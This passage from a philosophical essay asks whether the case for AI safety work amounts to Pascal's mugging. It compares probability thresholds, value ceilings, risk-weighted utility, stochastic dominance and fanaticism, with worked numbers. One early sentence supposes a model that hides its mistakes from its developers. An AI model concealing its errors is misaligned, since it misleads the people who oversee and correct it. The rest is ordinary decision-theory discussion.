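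This conclusion is much broader than the charge of Pascal's mugging. It applies to bednets and to doing nothing as much as to AI safety, and it doesn't depend on a tiny probability. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept it can still be guided by compassion or honesty. One objection is that people make sensible everyday decisions despite being unaware of many of the consequences. He answers that they understand everyday mechanisms far better and have a record of success with them. That answer is stronger when the stakes are galaxies and digital minds than when they are an AI catastrophe within a few decades, which would at least involve companies and governments that people can study.

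### When evidence breaks the symmetry

Defenders can reply that evidence about AI breaks the symmetry between helping and harming. Greaves allows for this in principle, because she counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if an action changes its probability in a definite way.

Even weak evidence can break the tie between opposite scenarios. Suppose someone initially thinks the programme has a 19-in-a-million chance of either causing a catastrophe or preventing one, with both equally likely. Evidence that is one and a half times as likely if the programme helps as if it harms would change the odds from even to 60 to 40 in favour of helping. The programme would then save about 31,000 lives in expectation. The mugger can't produce evidence of this kind, because his story gives Pascal no more reason to pay than to refuse.

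The reply is strongest when it concerns the danger itself, because researchers have watched AI systems behave in ways nobody intended and have no comparable evidence that leaving such behaviour uncorrected would make people safer. It is also fairly strong for work that takes few steps to reach its goal. If a team finds that a model hides its mistakes and changes the training, it can test the model again to see whether the change worked.

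It is weaker when the harm would come from people's reactions to the work. In the example of the company with a 10% limit, the research causes harm because it makes the system safer, so no test of the system could reveal the problem. The relevant evidence is about what the company would have done without the research. If it would have released the system at 15% risk anyway, the research removed six percentage points of risk, and if it would have waited, the research added nine.

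## Decision rules that give tiny probabilities little or no weight

Pascal could also keep his wallet by giving up the principle that he should always choose the option with the highest expected value. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several alternative rules that give very small probabilities little or no weight. If the case for reducing AI risk works like the mugging, someone who adopts one of these rules to escape the mugger should also lose interest in AI safety.

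The research programme from the earlier examples is a test of these rules. It has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today, and each of its 1,000 workers has a one-in-100-million chance. Bostrom's mugger, by comparison, has a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise.

Doing without such a rule also has a drawback. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that, given a few weak assumptions, anyone who accepts fanaticism should prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic would have to keep looking for actions that make it very slightly more likely.

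### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below a threshold as zero before calculating expected value. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in the early eighteenth century to solve a puzzle he had devised. In the modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds a dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. Bernoulli suggested ignoring the very long runs of tails that lead to the largest prizes.

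Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports three proposals for the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day. The mortality tables of the time gave odds of 10,189 to 1 against it. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die within a day, which he thought would keep nobody awake. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, uses about one in two quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row as something that won't happen. (Fifty tails actually has a chance of about one in 1.1 quadrillion, so this threshold excludes a run of 51 but not of 50.)

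| | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole society, 1 in 200 | counts | counts | counts |
| The programme, 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| One worker, 1 in 100 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Bostrom's mugger, 1 in 10¹⁶ | ignored | ignored | ignored |

All three thresholds rule out paying the mugger, but they have different implications for AI safety. Someone who follows Monton can justify joining the programme, while someone who follows Condorcet should think that the programme is worthwhile but that no individual's work on it is.

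Buffon's threshold is hard to defend. He inferred what people should ignore from what they do ignore, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the assumption that everyday reactions to risk are rational. A commenter on the forum LessWrong shows how to make money from people who share his threshold. In a lottery with 10,000 players, one player chosen at random pays $20,000 and the others each receive $1. Under his rule, everyone should ignore the one-in-10,000 chance of losing and play, and the organiser makes about $10,000.

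The comment replies to *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, in which Kaj Sotala looks for a less arbitrary threshold. He suggests ignoring a probability if a person who took every similar deal in their lifetime would expect to succeed less than once. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly gain nothing. An AI safety worker has only one career, so a one-in-100-million chance of success is also too small under this rule. But Sotala admits that the rule would probably also imply not wearing a seat belt, because a belt is unlikely to save any particular driver's life. He could require fewer expected successes, say one in a thousand lifetimes, but the choice of threshold would again be arbitrary.

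### What to ignore

For AI risk, what the threshold applies to matters even more. Suppose someone ignores every outcome with a probability below one in 10,000. A 1% risk of extinction is well above that threshold, but it is made up of many narrower outcomes, such as extinction between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055, each improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen sees no natural way to decide how finely to divide outcomes. Similarly, every possible order of a pack of cards is improbable enough to ignore, yet each shuffle produces one.

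Tail discounting avoids this problem by ranking possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends of the ranking. Suppose the threshold is Buffon's one in 10,000 and the worst outcome is extinction, with a probability of 1%. Tail discounting ignores 0.01 percentage points of that risk and counts the other 0.99. If a worker reduces the risk by one in 100 million, the whole reduction counts, and the worker still saves about 82 lives in expectation. The mugger's vast number of happy days is the best outcome in Pascal's ranking and has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal ignores it.

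Tail discounting therefore stops Bostrom's mugger without weakening the case for AI safety, even with a high threshold. Kosonen adds that even a tiny risk of extinction could count if there are reasonable chances of both better and worse futures, because extinction would then be in the middle of the ranking of outcomes.

But tail discounting doesn't justify refusing the stranger in Thornley's story, who offers to make God's coin land heads in return for a wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, far too high to ignore, so the tiny reduction that the stranger offers counts in full. Anyone who thinks the passer-by should refuse needs a threshold for how much an action changes the probability.

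Kosonen calls this kind of rule state discounting. Under it, the worker ignores the possibility that their choice decides whether a catastrophe happens when that possibility has a probability below the threshold. The No Difference argument has exactly this form, and it makes an AI safety career worthless on Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold.

State discounting can favour an option that is plainly worse. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that could extend humanity's future beyond the billion years left on Earth. Programme A has a 3% chance of extending it to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. Programme B is identical except in one case, with a probability of 1%, where humanity gets two billion years instead of five billion. So B has a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion, and A is never worse. But if the threshold is slightly above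 2% and people group the possibilities by how long humanity lasts, they ignore the chances of five billion years and prefer B, because 4% is more than 3%.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, even one whose threshold varies with the context, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

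### Pooling many small chances

The verdict on the worker also depends on whether people consider their chances separately or together. Kosonen's example is an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many countries have defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If each country ignores its own tiny chance to save the small cost of firing, the asteroid destroys them all. Although each country follows the rule, together they do far worse by their own standards than if they had all fired.

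To avoid this, Kosonen says, people who ignore small probabilities must consider whether all the people in their position together have a reasonable chance of success. The programme's 1,000 workers together have a one-in-100,000 chance, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Eleven such programmes would together exceed Buffon's threshold too, if their effects add up. Donations can be pooled in the same way. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, which Kosonen uses, $10,000 has a one-in-10-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, but $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance.

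Pooling doesn't rescue the mugger, because a googolplex of payments to him would be no more likely to succeed than one.

An individual might care about a pooled chance for several reasons. A group may have a duty to prevent a disaster, and its members may have a duty to do their part. An action can also contribute to a result without deciding it, as a vote helps elect a candidate who wins by thousands. And a person's decision to join may be evidence that similar people will join.

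A commenter on *Summary Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* finds none of this satisfactory for someone who judges actions only by their consequences. A worker can choose whether to join the programme, but not what the other 999 do. The chance that all 1,000 succeed together therefore applies to an option the worker doesn't have.

It is also unclear whom to include in the pool. If people on other planets face their own asteroids, what someone on Earth should do could depend on how many such people there are. And if the pool is large enough, hardly any probability will be small enough to ignore.

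*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) turns these difficulties into a dilemma. If pooling is reasonable, the case for AI safety survives, because the people working on it together have a fair chance of making a difference. If pooling is unreasonable, probability discounting leads groups to disaster and is itself implausible. The second half of this argument is weaker because, as Kosonen's thesis concludes, every rule for tiny probabilities has some implausible consequence. A defender of discounting could therefore accept this one, though they would also have to tell each country not to fire at the asteroid.

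Ignoring small probabilities might still undermine the case in another way, by excluding futures in which people settle the galaxy. Kosonen calculates that, without such futures, humanity would have to last an expected 265 years for a $10,000 gift to AI safety to add as many future lives as the 2.5 it would save through bednets. This assumes a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. Humanity would be expected to last that long if the extinction risk were a constant 0.38% a year, and Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century is lower, at about 0.18% a year. For asteroid detection, the equivalent requirement is 600 million years.

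### A ceiling on value

Gabriel Cramér, another mathematician who worked on Bernoulli's puzzle, wrote in 1728 that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from a larger fortune than from ten or twenty million coins. If value has an upper limit like this, the mugger can't make up for a low probability by promising more. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. If the mugger has one chance in 10¹⁶ of delivering, Pascal should refuse every offer if no number of happy days is worth more to him than 10¹⁶ times the value of one. That many days is about 27 trillion years.

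A ceiling affects the case for AI safety only if it is low enough to matter for eight billion people. As an illustration, suppose that saving n lives has the value

**M × n / (M + n)**

where M is the ceiling. Saving a few lives is worth almost exactly that number, but saving M lives is worth only half of M, and no number is worth more than M. The research programme then has these values:

| Ceiling | Programme's value, counting 8.2 billion lives | Programme's value, counting 10²⁴ lives |
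|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| 10 billion lives | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 trillion lives | 81,000 | 10 million |
| None | 82,000 | 10¹⁹ |

With a ceiling of a trillion lives, the programme keeps nearly all its value for people alive today but loses nearly all the value that came from the astronomical numbers. A mugger's promise to save lives, again with one chance in 10¹⁶ of being kept, would never be worth more than a ten-thousandth of a life. Five dollars spent on bednets, at $4,000 per life saved, does at least twelve times as much good. Any ceiling between ten billion and ten trillion lives preserves more than half of the programme's value and still justifies refusing this mugger.

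A ceiling can even strengthen the case if it applies to the value of everyone alive, rather than to the value of the lives someone saves, as in the table. Each extra person then adds a little less value than the one before, so losing everyone is more than 8.2 billion times as bad as losing one person. With the same formula and a ceiling of ten billion, it is about 15 billion times as bad, and the programme is worth about 149,000 lives.

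The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best-known axioms of rational choice imply that utility has limits, so a ceiling need not be an ad hoc response to Pascal's mugging. But these limits have strange consequences for ethics. With a ceiling of ten billion, the formula gives saving 990 billion people 99% of the greatest possible value. Someone who accepts it should therefore prefer saving 990 billion people for certain to a 98% chance of saving any larger number. Kosonen has also shown that combining a ceiling with the idea that everyone's welfare adds up can mean preferring a choice that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

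Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people instead of promising them happiness, so value needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. In a discussion of *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a recent comparison of possible rules, one commenter suggested the Kelly criterion, a gambler's formula for how much to bet to make a fortune grow as fast as possible. Under this formula, someone with a probability p of winning should never bet more than a fraction p of their wealth, so Pascal would give the mugger almost nothing. Another commenter pointed out that the formula has no lower bound, since it treats losing everything as infinitely bad. A gambler who follows it would pay a mugger 90% of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing practically all of it. The formula also isn't much use to AI safety workers, who can't bet again with the lives they save.

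### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Suppose a charity can protect one of two sites. Ten new species of bird will certainly settle at the first. The second has a 60% chance of attracting twenty and otherwise attracts none, so its expected number is higher, at twelve. Many people would still choose the first site, and according to Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity*, which gives this example, there is nothing unreasonable about that.

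The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight is the square of the probability, the uncertain site is worth 0.6² × 20, or 7.2 birds, which is less than ten.

Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Squaring that probability reduces the offer's value to 10⁻¹⁴ of a day, but the mugger can still win by raising the offer above 10³² days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Buchak also has to ignore sufficiently small probabilities to solve Bernoulli's puzzle.

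Squaring strengthens the case for the research programme, however, because extinction is the worst outcome and this kind of caution gives the worst outcome extra weight. Without the programme, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, which gets a weight of 0.99², or 0.9801. With it, the chance is 99.001%, and the weight rises by almost 0.00002, about twice the increase in the probability. The programme is therefore worth about 162,000 lives instead of 82,000, and each worker's share rises from 82 lives to 162.

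The result can reverse if extinction isn't the worst outcome. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. This needn't matter to someone who maximises expected utility, but Pettigrew shows that, with the same probabilities and values, someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might be required to bring human extinction forward. He also argues that morality requires people to give bad outcomes this extra weight.

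A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a trillion happy lives and a 40% chance of a trillion miserable ones, and that these are equally good and bad. Let the happy future have a value of 1, the miserable one −1 and painless extinction 0. Survival has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so it is better than extinction. With squared weights, its value is

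**−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28**

which is worse than extinction. On these weights, survival is better only if the chance of a happy future is above 71%. The research programme would do harm for anyone less hopeful than that.

Like other arguments about the quality of life in the far future, this one rests on probabilities for which nobody has good evidence. It also has little force for someone who counts only people alive today. A reply in the same journal, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argues that even a very cautious person could do better by working to reduce humanity's future dangers than by ending humanity to avoid them.

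Another question is whose caution should guide the decision. Buchak thinks people should be cautious by default when they choose on behalf of others. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that nobody has found a way to apply this principle to choices that affect which people will exist and how many. The reply in the journal adds that present actions may affect how future people feel about risk.

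Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues against such caution in general. Over a long series of moral decisions, gains and losses tend to even out, so all but the most cautious people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. This is persuasive for a donor who makes hundreds of separate gifts, but less so for an AI safety worker, who chooses perhaps one or two careers, or for humanity, which could not recover from extinction.

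### Wanting to make a difference oneself

A person can be cautious about their own contribution rather than about what happens to the world. They might want to be confident of having helped someone, and dislike the idea of spending 40 years on work that achieved nothing. For them, the worst outcome is having made no difference, rather than extinction, and a worker on the programme is almost certain to make no difference.

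The same method of weighting now has a completely different result. If p is someone's chance of making the difference and the catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people, their contribution is worth these numbers of lives:

| Weight | One worker | The programme | A whole society |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (no caution) | 82 | 82,000 | 41 million |
| p to the power of 1.1 | 13 | 26,000 | 24 million |
| p to the power of 1.5 | 0.008 | 260 | 2.9 million |
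| p squared | 0.0000008 | 0.8 | 205,000 |

Even slight caution removes most of the value of one worker's career. With squared weights, buying one bednet is better than joining the programme. So a person who is cautious about the fate of the world should value the worker's contribution at 162 lives, while someone equally cautious about their own impact should value it at less than a millionth of a life.

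Much of the unease about devoting one's life to AI safety may come from this wish to have achieved something. The wish is understandable, but it is a poor guide to what would help other people most. Suppose $4,000 can either save one life for certain through bednets or pay for a shelter that will save 1,000 people if there is a disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening. The shelter saves ten lives in expectation. A donor who squares the probability of making a difference values it at a tenth of a life and buys the bednets. This avoids the risk of wasting the money but leaves 1,000 people exposed to the disaster.

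The size of the group matters here too. With squared weights, the programme is worth 0.8 lives if its members evaluate it as a joint effort, but their separate contributions add up to 0.0008. A thousand people who each want to make a difference could therefore all reject a programme that they would value much more highly as a group.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to separate ordinary gambles from Pascalian ones without choosing a probability threshold in advance. He begins with a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts, that people should not choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails.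 Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so it dominates the first. Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option that no other option dominates.

On its own, this rule permits almost anything. It allows Pascal to keep his wallet, because paying lowers his chance of being at least as well off as he is now. But it also allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, which looks like a serious mistake.

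Tarsney's solution is to include everything else that is good or bad in the world. People who care about total value don't know how much of it there is apart from what they do, and this background uncertainty can be enormous. It blurs the difference between saving ten lives and saving none, since either could easily be part of a better or worse total. Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value dominates its rivals if the uncertainty is wide enough and extreme totals are not too improbable. He also shows that much more uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of a vast payoff.

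The effect is easy to calculate for a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak and fairly fat tails. Let ρ be the average distance of the background total from its central value. A probability p of a prize much larger than ρ dominates a certain gain of s roughly when

**p ≥ s / ρ**

provided that the gamble also has the higher expected value. If ρ is one billion lives, a person who could otherwise save one life for certain should accept gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports that Tarsney has suggested a practical threshold of about this size.

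The worker's chance of one in 100 million is above the threshold, so on Tarsney's rule the worker must prefer the programme to saving one life for certain. If the alternative is to save twenty lives for certain, the threshold rises to one in 50 million. The worker's chance is now below it, so the worker may choose either option, even though the programme still saves 82 lives in expectation. Bostrom's mugger asks for a wallet worth only one happy day, but the chance that he will keep his promise, one in 10¹⁶, is still too small, so Pascal may refuse.

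The protection against muggers disappears if the background uncertainty is much larger. Pascal would have to pay if ρ were above 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 340 billion full human lives. Anyone who thinks other galaxies might be full of happy or miserable beings could easily be that uncertain. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* says that people probably are extremely uncertain about the amount of value in the universe, and treats this as a reason to accept speculative gambles. It is odd that whether Pascal should pay the mugger depends on how uncertain he is about life in other galaxies.

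Tarsney's rule also leaves many choices open. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to have no ranking whenever neither option dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. The rule also doesn't help someone who cares about their own contribution, because the background total isn't part of what they are trying to improve. A worker in that position may choose either the programme or saving one life for certain, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the universe.

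## Whether one can reject the mugging and accept longtermism

Few people who work on AI risk would pay the mugger, and some of the best known have rejected any argument that depends on a tiny probability. But some philosophers whose arguments support this work have concluded that tiny probabilities of vast value can determine what people should do. Critics may suspect that advocates publicly deny using Pascal's reasoning while relying on it in their theory.

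### The disavowals

Yudkowsky says he invented the term "Pascal's mugging" for something he thought was a fallacy. When Karnofsky criticised explicit expected value calculations in 2011, Yudkowsky replied that he had told colleagues at the Singularity Institute "over and over" to stop arguing from a small probability of a large impact. He wrote that anyone who couldn't argue for a "medium probability" shouldn't bother. A colleague confirmed that he had said this, which suggests that some people at the institute were using such arguments.

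Yudkowsky's first reason was that multiplying a huge payoff by a small probability is an "argument-stopper". Someone who says the probability can be as small as you like no longer has to answer objections, and listeners may fairly suspect that the objections were good. His second, practical reason was that if some efforts have a medium chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, they will beat every effort with a tiny chance, provided that donors are willing to move their money. He still thought it would be stupid for the world to spend less than $10 million a year on making AI safe, because he considered an enormous impact from AI very likely.

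The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar statement in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In the paper, he answers the objection that a superintelligent AI would work out what is morally right and act on it. He doubts this but gives it some probability, and concludes that it lowers the risk from AI, but not to zero. His main argument would work equally well for a risk of one in a quadrillion, and readers might take "nonzero" to mean "very small". He therefore adds in the footnote that he is not "in the business of making Pascal's Wager-type arguments" and puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, though this is only a baseline risk.

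### What Greaves and MacAskill say about fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism "one of the most plausible ways" in which their case for strong longtermism might fail. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand. If so, expected value may be a poor guide when probabilities are extremely small, and the case for strong longtermism might fail for the same reason.

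They reply that the theories that avoid fanaticism have worse problems, and that the probabilities may not be small enough to raise the issue. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. They think the chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would avert a catastrophe is higher than that, at one in 100,000 or more.

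The second reply works less well for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill give a $10,000 donor one chance in ten billion of making the difference. (They say this assumes a $10 billion programme, but the figure fits a $1 billion one.) They admit that they are unlikely to find everyday decisions that depend on so small a chance. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and people may have other reasons for wearing one. They suspect that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, so they trust their judgement about society over their judgement about the donor. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine their case. They don't endorse fanaticism outright, but the smaller the donation, the more they depend on the claim that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

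### The devil's 50,000 trades

For that claim they cite an argument from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). The paper introduces it with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

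Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*, which is nearly the same as being fanatical.
- It is *timid*. At some point it allows a person to refuse a slightly less likely payoff, no matter how much bigger that payoff is.
- It is *non-transitive*. One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

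If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Repeating this trade creates a chain of options, each better than the one before, that runs from a certain payoff to a larger payoff with any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last option is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Under timid theories, the best choice can depend on events in distant times and places that nobody can affect, while reckless theories lead to the pursuit of infinite value that Barrett describes.

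People who work on AI safety can accept this result without being reckless. The ticket's probability falls to one in 100,000, the research programme's chance in the earlier examples, after about 11,500 trades. It falls to the single worker's chance, one in 100 million, after about 18,400 trades, and to that of Bostrom's mugger, one in 10¹⁶, after about 36,800. A timid person who starts refusing at the 25,000th trade can therefore join the programme and still refuse the mugger. But unless value has a ceiling, it is hard to say why the 25,000th trade is a mistake if the one before it wasn't.

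The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the deathbed story. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable way to refuse the devil, but someone who sets decision theory aside for huge values can't then use it to prove that 10²⁴ future lives make AI safety the best use of money.

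### Wilkinson and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson recommends accepting fanaticism, but he doesn't think the chain of trades settles the matter, because someone could refuse one of the trades. He considers another argument stronger. It involves the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The argument goes like this, with numbers like those in the earlier examples.

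Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-100-million chance of saving any number of people. The donor also cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including how well people lived in the Indus Valley, and is unsure of that total by the equivalent of about a billion lives. (The figure is unrealistic, but the argument works as long as such uncertainty is possible.) By the rough formula for stochastic dominance given earlier, a gamble with a chance above one in a billion then dominates saving one life if its prize is large enough. The donor must therefore take the one-in-100-million gamble when the prize is that large.

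Now suppose the donor could spend years on excavations and find out exactly how well those people lived. Whatever the excavations revealed, both options would then include the same known amount of past value, and the donor would go back to preferring the certain life. So the donor must take the gamble today while knowing that every possible discovery would reverse the decision. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The donor could avoid it by letting the choice depend on what actually happened in the Indus Valley, but Wilkinson thinks that is even worse.

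Fanatics, like people who reject fanaticism, can face the problem of knowing in advance that they will want to change their minds. Bernoulli's coin game has an infinite expected value, but any actual game pays a finite prize. Someone who maximises expected value would always exchange that prize for another game, and they know this before the first toss. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

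Even if Wilkinson is right, his conclusion gives little support to AI safety in particular. In his example, the fanatic funds research on positronium, and a large enough payoff from that research would outweigh AI safety as easily as it outweighs bednets. A fanatic would also have to choose near-certain extinction over a secure and happy future for humanity if the small remaining chance led to something good enough.

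### A pint for the future of humanity

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* imagines a mugger who needs no magic, because he can take the enormous payoff from published research on humanity's future. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the beer, he says, also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the only one that will work.

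Pascal puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion. If it is real, he gives the story about the brewery one chance in a million, so the combined chance is one in a quadrillion. The mugger hands him papers by Bostrom and others, and the two agree that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, or ten quadrillion lives in all. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before then. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days, so Pascal buys the pint. (Balfour's mugger says 200 days, which is a slip.)

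The mugging depends on the longtermist premise. If Pascal counted only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the pint would be worth about four hours of one person's life. If he spent the same £2 (roughly $2.50) on bednets, which save a life for every $4,000 spent, it would buy about twelve days of life.

Even if Pascal is a longtermist, he has a good reason to refuse, because AI safety is a better use of the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $2.50 given to AI safety has about one chance in 40 trillion of averting a catastrophe, which is 25 times the chance that the pint would. Both would save the same future, so the comparison doesn't depend on how many people that future contains. This is Yudkowsky's practical reason for refusing. It is harder to use against Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a payoff that no ordinary charity claims to provide.

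One in 40 trillion is also a very small chance, so a critic could call Pascal's gift another mugging. But such gifts add up, unlike pints, so Pascal can reasonably treat his as part of a larger effort.

Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him for the rest of his life, since every action has some effect on the risk of extinction. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two shops. On the way to one, he might crash into an envoy who is about to agree a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. Pascal replies that this shop's calming blue packaging might stop some future leader from making a rash decision, while the other shop's bright orange might provoke one. The mugger points out that the two scenarios needn't be equally probable. For someone who maximises expected value, the slightest difference in probability would outweigh convenience, and in another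 case it might require murder.

This too depends on the longtermist premise. Suppose one route raises the risk of extinction by one in 10¹⁸. With 10¹⁴ expected future lives at stake, the expected loss from taking it is two days of life, which would justify a long detour. If Pascal counts only people alive today, the expected loss is about 14 seconds. Balfour's problem is serious for longtermists who put no limit on the influence of tiny probabilities, but it has little force against an argument for AI safety that counts only the present population.

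### Whether the mugger and the longtermist deserve the same answer

A critic might still say that any reason to refuse the mugger is also a reason to refuse a longtermist who asks for money. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, thinks the simplest form of this worry is easy to answer. Keeping the money, or spending it elsewhere, also has a tiny chance of doing enormous good, and there are fairly good arguments that paying the mugger doesn't have the highest expected value. Someone who maximises expected value could then refuse the mugger and still give to the longtermist.

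A harder version of the worry considers every possible outcome of an action, however strange. If value grows faster than probability shrinks as outcomes get stranger, the sum of probability times value doesn't converge, and we can't use expected value to rank any actions. This is as much a problem for someone deciding whether to cross the road as for a longtermist. Everyone who sets no limit on value needs a solution, and most solutions limit the influence of tiny probabilities in some way.

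Whether the limit excludes longtermist projects then depends on where it is set. Kokotajlo thinks it is hard to justify a limit that excludes them but allows ordinary precautions. The argument is convincing for a large programme but less so for the $10,000 donor, for whom Greaves and MacAskill couldn't find a clear everyday comparison.

### Positions a person can hold

People who support work on AI risk can combine their views about the future and about tiny probabilities in several ways:

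| Position | What the case for AI safety needs | Whether its holder can refuse the mugger |
|---|---|---|
| High risk without longtermism | The work saves enough people now alive to be worth its cost | Yes |
| Longtermism with ordinary probabilities | The effort as a whole has a fair chance of success | Yes, with some reason to give tiny chances little weight |
| Longtermism with fanaticism | Nothing else offers a better chance of as large a payoff | Only if the promise is too improbable for its size, or the money does more good elsewhere |

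All three positions are consistent. The first depends on the calculation for people now alive. That calculation doesn't use tiny probabilities, so someone who holds this position can leave the puzzle about them unsolved. But leaving out future people doesn't by itself answer the mugger, because Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, who is already alive.

Someone who holds the second position has to say what their limit on small chances applies to. The essay *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues, like one of the replies to Thorstad, that a 1% credence in a vast future is enough to make the expected stakes high. A 1% credence isn't Pascalian, but if the research programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and humanity then has a 1% chance of a vast future, the programme has only a one-in-ten-million chance of securing that future. Each of its 1,000 workers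 has a one-in-100-million chance of averting the catastrophe and a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing the vast future. A worker who ignores chances below one in a billion can therefore count the people alive today but must leave out the vast future, unless the limit applies to the programme as a whole.

The third position allows people to refuse a particular mugger. Fanaticism concerns how to act given the probabilities, so a fanatic can still think the mugger's promise becomes less believable as fast as the promised payoff grows. But a fanatic can't object to an argument merely because it relies on a tiny probability.

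It is inconsistent to say both that tiny probabilities should never decide anything and that AI safety would be worth funding however small its chance of success. Yudkowsky and Häggström make only the first claim, and Wilkinson's argument supports something like the second, so the contradiction is mostly between different people. Bostrom is a harder case. If Wilkinson reads the mugging dialogue correctly, Bostrom thinks it absurd to pay for a one-in-10¹⁶ chance. Yet four years later he argued that a cut in risk of one in 10²⁰, ten thousand times smaller, would be worth more than a billion lives. He could say that he was only working out what expected value implies, but then the passage gives a reason to act only to those who accept expected value at such extremes.

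### Changing the argument to suit the audience

An advocate who believes both arguments does nothing wrong by talking about present lives to a politician and about the far future to a philosopher. A vegetarian can likewise mention health to one friend and animal welfare to another without deceiving either.

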